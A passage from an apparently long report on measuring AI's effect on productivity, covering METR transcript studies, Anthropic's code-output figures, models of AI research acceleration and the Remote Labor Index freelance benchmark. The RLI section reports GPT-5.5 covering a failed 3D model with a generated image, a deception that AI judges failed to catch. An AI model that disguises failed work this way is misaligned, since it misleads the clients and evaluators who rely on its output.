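| 20 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

The uplift on old tasks stays below 2 however fast coding becomes, because half of the old day was spent on work other than coding. If two researchers studied the same programmer at a coding speedup of 20, one could correctly report a gain of 1.9 and the other a gain of 10.5.

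The ordering assumes that people know how much time AI saves them, and METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that. A programmer might believe AI helps and move two hours a day from other work to coding, even though AI makes coding take 19% longer, as it did for the developers in that trial. The uplift would then be 0.91 on old tasks and 0.89 on new tasks, and value would fall to 0.84 of its former level, below both. METR adds that people may spend time with AI to learn skills for later, and that the boundaries between tasks are often arbitrary.

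The uplift on new tasks is most misleading for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them much quicker. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt, but hadn't bothered with earlier tools that already cut the effort a great deal. In an invented example, an app takes 200 hours to build by hand, ten with an older tool and one with a newer tool. The newer tool is 200 times faster than working by hand, a saving of 199 hours. But someone who declined to build the app when it took ten hours must have valued it at less than ten hours of their time, so they gain less than nine hours by building it now.

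A similar error can affect estimates that start from old tasks. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who calculated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for a request by about 80%. The 11% is based on the mix of jobs before AI, which by itself should make the result a lower bound. But the 80% is based on requests that people chose to send to Claude. Someone who writes memos for a living will give Claude the memos on which it saves the most time, and it may save far less on the rest. METR therefore thinks the estimate is probably too high.

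METR's trials come closest to measuring uplift on old tasks, because the developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Transcripts and counts of merged code measure uplift on new tasks. In METR's survey, technical workers reported a larger gain in speed than in value, as the inequality predicts.

### METR's own transcripts

In January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff produced 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR used them to test whether transcripts could replace expensive trials. GPT-4o shortened each transcript, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. METR instructed GPT-5 to ignore failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and fixes for trivial bugs that the engineer would not have made.

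To measure the time people spent, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. It counted each period only once, even if someone was working with several agents. This method misses longer stretches people spent reading the agent's output without typing, which would overstate the time saved.

Each person's average time-savings factor, the time without AI divided by the time with it, was between 2.1 and 11.6, or about 1.5 to 13 with statistical uncertainty included. The person with the highest factor used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on a typical active day and had more than two main agents running on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents. METR suspects that running agents in parallel saves more time, and that its trials may have understated the benefit of AI because developers worked on one issue at a time.

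METR calls these factors a soft upper bound on each person's true uplift because several things could inflate them. On 34 test cases, GPT-5's time estimates were usually within two to three times those of METR's staff, but most were too long. GPT-5 may also have counted work as successful because the user left without complaining, and METR's staff are faster at their specialities than a typical experienced engineer. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had worked on particular days, every answer was below the figure calculated from the transcripts.

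Cadillac tasks, meaning work that nobody would have done without AI, also inflate the time-saving factors. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that about three and a half of them, accounting for 47% of the estimated time, were work of this kind. The largest saving METR found for a single transcript was 196-fold. The user had typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 tools for organising knowledge, which GPT-5 estimated would take a person 13 hours. Without an agent, the user might well have looked at only three or four of them.

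Finally, most of the staff used Claude Code for only part of the day. The middle person of the seven had a factor of 3.9 but used Claude Code for about two hours on each active day. If that person works eight hours a day and AI changes nothing else, those two hours replace 7.7 hours of work by hand, and the whole day replaces 13.7. The factor for the whole day is 13.7/8, or 1.7, and even this is an uplift on new tasks. METR calls the bound soft because AI could also save a lot of time on work that Claude Code doesn't record, though METR doubts that it did so for these seven people.

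### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to study 41 contributors with permission to change code directly in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the median estimate. It then divided those hours among the days when people committed code for the pull request, and added up each person's hours for each day. If a total exceeds 24 hours, no engineer could have done that work in a day without AI.

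| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days worth at least 24 hours rose from 2.0% to 8.2% in a year. The 2.0% is only two days out of 101, with a 90% interval of 0.7% to 5.8%. The second half of 2025 provides a firmer baseline, nine days in 1,000, and the share has risen about ninefold from that level. Epoch AI's intervals assume that the days are independent, but the same 41 people supplied all of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, a change this large is hard to attribute to chance.

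Coding benchmark scores rose fast during 2025, but neither column shows an increase until the first quarter of 2026. Models may have had to become reliable enough for engineers to leave large pieces of work to them, in which case steady gains on a benchmark would produce a sudden change in practice. OpenAI's engineers may also have changed how they worked for reasons unrelated to the models, such as a larger team or a backlog of planned features.

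The three judge models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked pull requests by size very similarly, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. Their estimates of the number of hours differed much more. On the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

This disagreement affects the estimated amount of work more than its increase over the year. If the middle estimates are all twice the true times, the 8.2% of days in the last column involved at least 12 hours' worth of work instead of 24, but the increase remains. A change in the judges' error over time would be more serious because it could distort the trend. If newer agents write longer code to do the same thing, all three judges could mistake the extra length for extra work. Epoch AI told the judges to treat line counts as a weak signal and assess the difficulty of the change, but it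 had no human estimates for these pull requests to check the judges' estimates against.

Epoch AI describes its figure as an upper bound on the time saved because the judges estimated how long it would take to reproduce exactly what the engineers built. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built differently. Someone who merges 30 hours' worth of code in a day has not saved 20 hours if they would otherwise have written a simpler version by hand in eight. The bound allows for this change in tasks, but not for the judges' mistakes or for errors in when the work was dated. For example, an engineer who worked on a change for three days but committed it all on the third would seem to have done three days' work in one.

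### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The most widely quoted figure of this kind comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

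The post gives its baseline as 2024 in one passage and 2021 to 2025 in another. Since output was already rising in 2025, an eightfold increase over the 2021 to 2025 baseline would mean a slightly larger increase over 2024. The figure is also an average across everyone who contributed merged code in the past twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise.

Anthropic counts lines of code, and it says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason to pad the code. It also reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. These staff work for the company that sells the model, and Anthropic reports no blind reviews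 like those METR's maintainers carried out.

Some of the additional code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were evidently useful, but Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years saved would therefore exaggerate their value, as it would for the personal apps.

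Faster coding has also shifted delays to code review. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, as it has for many open-source maintainers, and that an automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed changes before they merge. If people review less of the code, the volume merged becomes a weaker sign that the code meets their standards.

### From code output to researcher output

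Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff could be doing if they produce eight times as much code. The model starts from a standard formula in economics called the Cobb-Douglas function:

*Y* = *C*^*b* × *O*^(1 − *b*).

Here *Y* is the value of a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of everything else the researcher does, and *b* is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If AI multiplies code output by *M* and leaves other work unchanged, the researcher's output rises by the factor

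*U* = *M*^*b*.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so *b* = 0.5. With an eightfold speedup (*M* = 8) instead of the fourfold one in the ten-hour example, the uplift in value, *U*, is 8^0.5, or 2.83. In Kwa's terms, AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every researcher work 2.83 times faster at everything.

The formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When the elasticity is low, more code is of little use without more planning and analysis, and when it is high, extra code can take the place of other work. In the Cobb-Douglas function the elasticity is exactly 1. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa tried a range of values and, for each, calculated how much AI must have sped up coding for output to rise eightfold.

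| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes because researchers adjust how much time they spend coding. At an elasticity of 0.5, they soon have all the code they can use and turn to other work. In a ten-hour day, coding falls from five hours to 1.7, so AI must make coding 23 times faster to raise code output eightfold. Time for other work rises from five hours to 8.3, so researchers produce two-thirds more of it. At an elasticity of 2, they spend 8.3 hours coding, leaving only 1.7 for other work, and a 4.8-fold speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The speedup is much larger at the lower elasticity, but researchers have less use for the extra code,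 so the overall gain is nearly the same.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise in code output to rule out very low elasticities. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, a researcher who used to split the day evenly between the two could at most double the output of both, even if coding came to take no time. An eightfold rise would then be impossible. An elasticity of 0.3 is possible but would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa considers implausible.

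The close agreement is partly a coincidence. For elasticities near 1, the change in the estimate depends on −ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2, which is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4. The eightfold rise in code output is close to that. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. The method could therefore become much less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

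The result is also much more sensitive to *b*, the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI, than to the elasticity. The simple formula gives 8^0.3, or 1.9, if that share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%. The estimate is above 2 only if the share was more than a third. Kwa calls 50% roughly the median of what people find reasonable, and acknowledges that a thorough analysis would vary it. Data from Anthropic on how its researchers divided their time before 2025 would reduce the uncertainty more than further work on the elasticity.

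### Wordy and low-value code

The model also assumes that a line of code is as useful now as it was before AI. Kwa relaxes this assumption in several ways. In one, AI speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick script for a chart, more than high-stakes code, such as the code that controls an expensive training run, which is probably the case. Kwa supposes that low-stakes code gets a 27-fold speedup and high-stakes code a threefold one, and that the two kinds can't easily replace each other. Researcher uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the coding was low-stakes to begin with.

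Agents may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers worked on some issues where they could use AI and others where they couldn't. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers researcher uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

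Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Anthropic's chart shows code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa has not noticed newer models being much wordier. Most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 would then be code that adds functionality, though that functionality may not be worth much. The 1.83 figure comes from early 2025 tools, so it is only weak evidence of how wordy today's agents are.

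Low-value code is harder to adjust for. At METR, Kwa has seen colleagues generate a viewer for the links between a project's tasks, a web page for monitoring agents, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for one check. Nobody would have written these by hand. Kwa puts a lower limit on the value of such code. If AI makes it 25 times faster to produce and people still choose to spend an hour on it, then code that would take 25 hours by hand must be worth at least one hour of their ordinary work, or 4% of the value of 25 ordinary hours.

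That limit holds only if researchers spend their time sensibly. Some may write code because working with agents is fun, or because their employer encourages it. Kwa's method counts that time as evidence of how useful code has become, even if the code does nothing for their research.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that a twofold uplift for a researcher is plausible but objects to inferring so much from one measure. Rush suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times wordier and that about half of it could have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, for which the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about whose code the figure covers. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa.

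| Assumption | Rise in useful code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| All lines are equally useful | 8 | 2.83 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 8 | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, with code 1.83 times wordier | 4.4 | 1.84 to 2.08 |
| Rush's figures, in the simple formula | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Allowing for all of this, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The true figure could be higher, because the model includes no benefit from AI in the rest of a researcher's job. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. But Rush's assumptions are no less reasonable than Kwa's, and public data can't show which are right. Anthropic could narrow the gap by having engineers rate the usefulness of a random sample of merged changes from 2024 and 2026, without knowing which year each came from.

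### From researcher output to AI progress

In April 2026, two months before it published the eightfold figure, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview with a safety report called a system card. The report said that Anthropic's technical staff, when surveyed, had estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive. But Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the overall pace of its progress.

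The statement was about AI's contribution, and progress from all causes may well have doubled. Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the start of the new trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It had also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

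Researchers can be far more productive without AI progress speeding up to match, because new ideas also need computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the system card. Greenblatt's rough formula is

research progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45.

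With computing power held constant, Kwa's 2.83 gives 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Greenblatt adds that only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from this kind of research, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or about 1.5, times as fast. On these assumptions, a company could merge eight times as much code and get nearly three times as much from each researcher, yet improve its models only one and a half times as fast, so Anthropic's two statements are compatible.

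The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for researchers' share, which would put the effect on overall progress between about 1.2 and 1.7. The two statements would still be compatible, because that whole range is below 2.

Greenblatt also rejected the system card's claim that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic had observed. If a 40-fold gain only doubles the pace, the exponent on researchers' work can be no more than about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would speed up progress by only 1.3 times. By Greenblatt's formula, a gain of about 5.3 times would double the pace. If that formula is right, a fourfold gain would put Anthropic much closer to doubling than it believed. Greenblatt doubted the fourfold gain too, and guessed in April that the true researcher uplift was about 1.55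 times.

By the autumn, the April estimate was out of date. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase in pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how it built Mythos Preview.

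Anthropic's own estimates had risen too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more in late September. It also reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR believes Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

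METR's estimate is also uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the conclusion depends on it. The twofold pace describes improvement on benchmarks, mostly on tasks with clear answers, so it can't serve as an external check on benchmark scores, even though METR had far more access to the company than anyone who counts merged code from outside.

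## Paid freelance projects as a test of AI agents

Counts of merged code measure how much AI companies produce, but not whether an outside client would pay for it. *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) comes closer to measuring that. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 projects that professionals had already completed, gave AI agents the same instructions, and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The projects span 23 fields, from architecture to audio production, and are worth about $144,000 in total, according to the professionals. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

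Most RLI projects are not software work, so RLI can show whether the models that lead on coding also do better at other paid work. It is not a direct test of whether coding scores are too high.

### How evaluators judge a project

Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of their past work for $41 on average. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished result. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much larger projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that AI companies can't train models on them.

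One brief asks for a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a pointed oval stone instead of a rectangular one. The client wants a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Scale AI, the data company that developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, describes a 2025 attempt at what appears to be the same project. The agent ignored the client's file and submitted two AI-generated images of rings that didn't match each other. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety considered Claude Fable 5's ring much better but still unprofessional, because the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded.

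Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's, and the majority decides. They overlook small flaws if the professional's work has similar ones. In the 2025 study, they had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11 minutes on average.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this figure means little when almost all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the results would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every result that evaluators had accepted and checked 50 random projects for work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. They found no wrongful rejections, but with a sample of 50, the true rate could be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's success rate at the time.

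It is also unclear what score a competent person would get, because the professional's work sets the standard and so succeeds by definition. In METR's review of coding patches, maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human-written patches. Mazeika and colleagues did not test how a second freelancer would do with the same RLI brief, but evaluators would presumably reject some of that work too, so 41.3% may be closer to a typical freelancer's level than it seems.

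### Which work the index covers

The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and game development are among the largest. Web development and data extraction also involve programming, but the researchers left out back-end, desktop and mobile development because evaluators could not easily judge the results in a web browser. The remaining software projects are mostly websites, browser games and interactive charts.

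Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor the Center for AI Safety, in its 2026 update, report a separate automation rate for software, and readers can't work one out from the overall rate. For example, if a fifth of the projects were software, Claude Fable 5's 38 successes in mid-2026 would fit any software success rate from zero to 79%.

The examples suggest that agents did well when a project required only code. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed an interactive web chart to a professional standard, and Mazeika and colleagues considered simple projects of this kind well within agents' abilities. Agents did worse when the result also had to look good. One brief asks for a browser game, "Mega Merge", in which falling objects combine when they match, with realistic collisions, music, sound effects and a layout that works on phones. A coding benchmark could test whether matching objects combine,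 but evaluators also rejected working web games whose graphics were not good enough to sell.

This difference in content probably explains most of the gap between RLI and coding benchmark scores in 2025, when leading agents solved more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent's failure to animate an advertisement does not show that its coding score is too high.

The choice of projects also affects the automation rate. The researchers excluded content writing, partly because AI could already do many such projects, and this makes the rate lower than it would be for a fuller sample of freelance work. They also excluded projects that require teamwork or conversations with a client, which probably makes the rate higher.

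### From 6 successes to 99

The last column of this table is calculated from the published rates, all of which match whole numbers of projects out of 240.

| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
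| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first increase, from six successes to ten, could be due to chance, but the later ones are too large for that. With 240 projects, the 95% interval is about 11% to 20% for Fable 5 and 35% to 47% for Fable 5.2. The three models that scored between 17.9% and 21.3% are too close to rank with confidence.

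The Center for AI Safety first gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. The final figure of 15.8% implies it succeeded on three of them.

The November results come from Anthropic, which launched the new model on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and published the scores in a table on its product page. Anthropic does not say there who ran the agents or judged their work, and refers readers to the model's system card for its methods. Outside judges seem likely, since the Center for AI Safety states that Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, carries out RLI's human evaluations, although The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes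 them to the center itself. Anthropic also notes that it ran one of the other benchmarks in the table internally, but attaches no such note to RLI. Still, 41.3% is a company's figure for its own product, so it deserves more caution than the July results.

Anthropic's table also allows a comparison with coding benchmarks.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% | 41.3% |
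| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% | 17.9% |

FrontierCode ranks the four models in the same order as RLI, and FrontierSWE swaps only the middle two, which are one project apart on RLI. But the gaps between models don't match. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points on FrontierCode but by 20 on RLI. Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by 13 points on FrontierCode but by only about three on RLI. A client could have used the coding scores to guess which model was best at freelance work, but not by how much.

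Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is its best model for designing objects, animations and 3D scenes, which make up a large part of RLI and very little of a coding benchmark. This strength could explain much of the jump. Better image reading is not enough to explain it, because GPT-6 Astra nearly matches Fable 5.2 on a chart-reading test (71.0% against 73.4%) but has half its automation rate.

### Better models and more generous conditions

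The agents tested in July 2026 also worked under much better conditions than those tested in 2025. In the original study, an attempt cost $2.34 on average and at most $30, and sessions in the main computer-use scaffold ended after an hour by default. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed each project 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor if needed, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Agents ran in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with an added tool for operating graphical programs, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications.

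The center also added a second agent as a critic. After the first agent finishes, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it did not measure how much the critic or any other change added to the scores.

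Running an old model under the new conditions would most clearly separate the effect of the model from that of the conditions. The center did not report such a test, but its results put a rough upper limit on the effect of the conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% under the new conditions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% under the old ones. If Opus 4.8 is at least as capable as Opus 4.6, the new conditions would at most double the older model's score. Fable 5 scored nearly four times as high as Opus 4.6, so the remaining factor of about 1.9 must come from the better model, its larger budget, or a greater ability to benefit from the new conditions.

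The larger budget probably mattered less than its size suggests, because Fable 5 cost more per word of text it processed and the center set the limits so that most projects could finish without reaching them. But the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 10 and 20 successes.

Similar claims are harder to make about Fable 5.2 because Anthropic's table doesn't give the scaffold or budget for RLI. The table does show that Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort, while a FrontierCode result for the same model used "xhigh". The jump from 17.9% to 41.3% therefore doesn't seem to come from giving the new model the maximum time to think.

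### Replacing the evaluators with an AI judge

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built an AI judge that opens the agent's and the professional's work in the relevant applications, inspects both and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. People had accepted 3.3% of the work by four earlier models, and the center adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about the same share. It then applied the judge to two newer models with the same threshold.

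| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship).

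The center concludes that an automated judge can track relative progress but can't measure absolute ability. That is too generous if relative progress includes the rate of improvement. The average acceptance rate of the two new models was about 2.2 times that of the earlier ones according to human judges, but about six times as high according to the AI judge. A forecaster with only the automated scores would have known that the new models were better but greatly overestimated the improvement.

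Matching the judge to human decisions on old models did not prevent this, because the new models made different mistakes. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce realistic images from it. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so it used an image generator to create an attractive picture instead. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the room to notice the deception. AI judges are still poor at operating 3D software, so they tend to miss the same faults as the agents they judge.

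Human evaluators may face a milder version of this problem. In 2025, many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less and need more time as the work improved. Rechecking every success was also easy when the best agent had six, but takes far more work with 99. It matters more too, because a project counts as a success if nobody notices its faults in 20 minutes.

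### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety tested this assumption by grouping RLI's projects by how long they had taken the professional. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so the center decided not to calculate time horizons for RLI.

This is partly because people and AI find different things difficult. Models still struggled to transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. But they could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. The center still considers the time horizon accurate within specific fields such as coding.

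The mix of fields could also hide an effect of project length. If long projects tend to be in fields that suit AI, success could fall with length within every field and still look flat overall, much as the mix of tasks can distort merge rates on GitHub. The center did not publish the relationship between length and success within each field. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on only 20 projects, an average of four per group if the projects are split into five groups. The professionals reported their own hours, and Mazeika and colleagues have times for only 84% of the projects.

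Even so, the result means forecasters can't use a model's coding time horizon to estimate how much other freelance work it could do. A model that can usually complete eight-hour programming tasks may fail at a one-hour job in another field.

### Why the dollar totals are not earnings

Scale AI wrote in its launch post that Manus "earned" $1,720, compared with $143,991 for the people who originally did the work. The researchers calculated the $1,720 by adding up what people had charged for the projects on which evaluators accepted Manus's work, and no client paid Manus.

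Those prices are also uncertain. Professionals reported them from memory or records, and estimated a fair price where there was no sale. The researchers found some of the work online or commissioned it themselves. Because agents complete few projects, their dollar totals also depend heavily on which ones they complete. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on five, but Grok 4's total was $858 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was $1,280.

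An agent that sold its work would probably earn less than a human is paid for the same work. If many people could produce an acceptable logo for a few dollars, clients would have little reason to keep paying a designer's rate. The agent's owner would also have to find clients, meet deadlines and give refunds for faulty work.

Mazeika and colleagues propose another measure, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing all the projects:

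autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful option for each project) / (sum of all human prices).

The cheapest option is either the professional or an AI agent whose work evaluators accepted. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking results, although a client can't know in advance which attempts will succeed.

The break-even rule for developers' time also applies to a client's money. A client who tries AI first, and hires a person if it fails, saves money on average only if trying the AI and checking its work cost less than the human price times the AI's chance of success. For a $200 project and Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the limit is about $32. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150. It may often have spent much less, but a client who used the whole budget would have lost money on a typical project despite the record score. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the limit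 rises to about $83. A client who can tell which projects suit AI would do better than this calculation suggests.

Real clients also talk to the people they hire. RLI's original instructions barred agents from asking questions, and evaluators judged the work without letting agents respond to their comments. Agents might therefore sell more work than the automation rate implies if clients could ask for one more revision. On the other hand, the researchers made sure each brief contained everything needed for the project, which real clients often fail to do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on RLI to accompany real usefulness, but argue that its tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions.

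A direct test would have agents compete for jobs on a platform such as Upwork and record how often clients hired them, asked for revisions, demanded refunds or came back with more work. RLI measures none of these outcomes. The platform would already have most of these records, but it earns money from the jobs it arranges, so its analysis would count as company data. Falling demand for human freelancers would not prove that agents were doing the work well either.

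Epoch AI tested agents on work that the judges could use. It gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of people. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then covered six models, including the two in its title, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. An agent can satisfy two-thirds of a list of requirements and still produce work that an employer would not accept. These trials were unpaid and took place at a single organisation, so they do not show what agents could earn either.

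## Hiring and spending in freelance and software labour markets

If AI agents can do work that clients used to buy from people, clients' spending and hiring should eventually change. Unlike the judges in the Remote Labor Index, the clients in labour-market data are spending their own money. But these data rarely show who or what did the work, or how well. Most also cover all kinds of work, not just software, so they are only an indirect check on coding benchmarks. Demand has fallen for some work that AI can do, but neither the timing nor the size of the falls matches the rise in coding scores.

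### How cheaper software could hide automation

Suppose agents do a share *s* of programmers' work unaided, at negligible cost, so that a piece of software needs only 1 − *s* as much human work as before. If competition passes the whole saving on to clients, the price falls in the same proportion and clients buy more software. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, the total amount of human programming changes by the factor

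(1 − *s*)^(1 − ε).

| Share of work done by agents | Human work if ε = 0.5 | Human work if ε = 1 | Human work if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −11% | no change | +12% |
| 60% | −37% | no change | +58% |
| 80% | −55% | no change | +124% |

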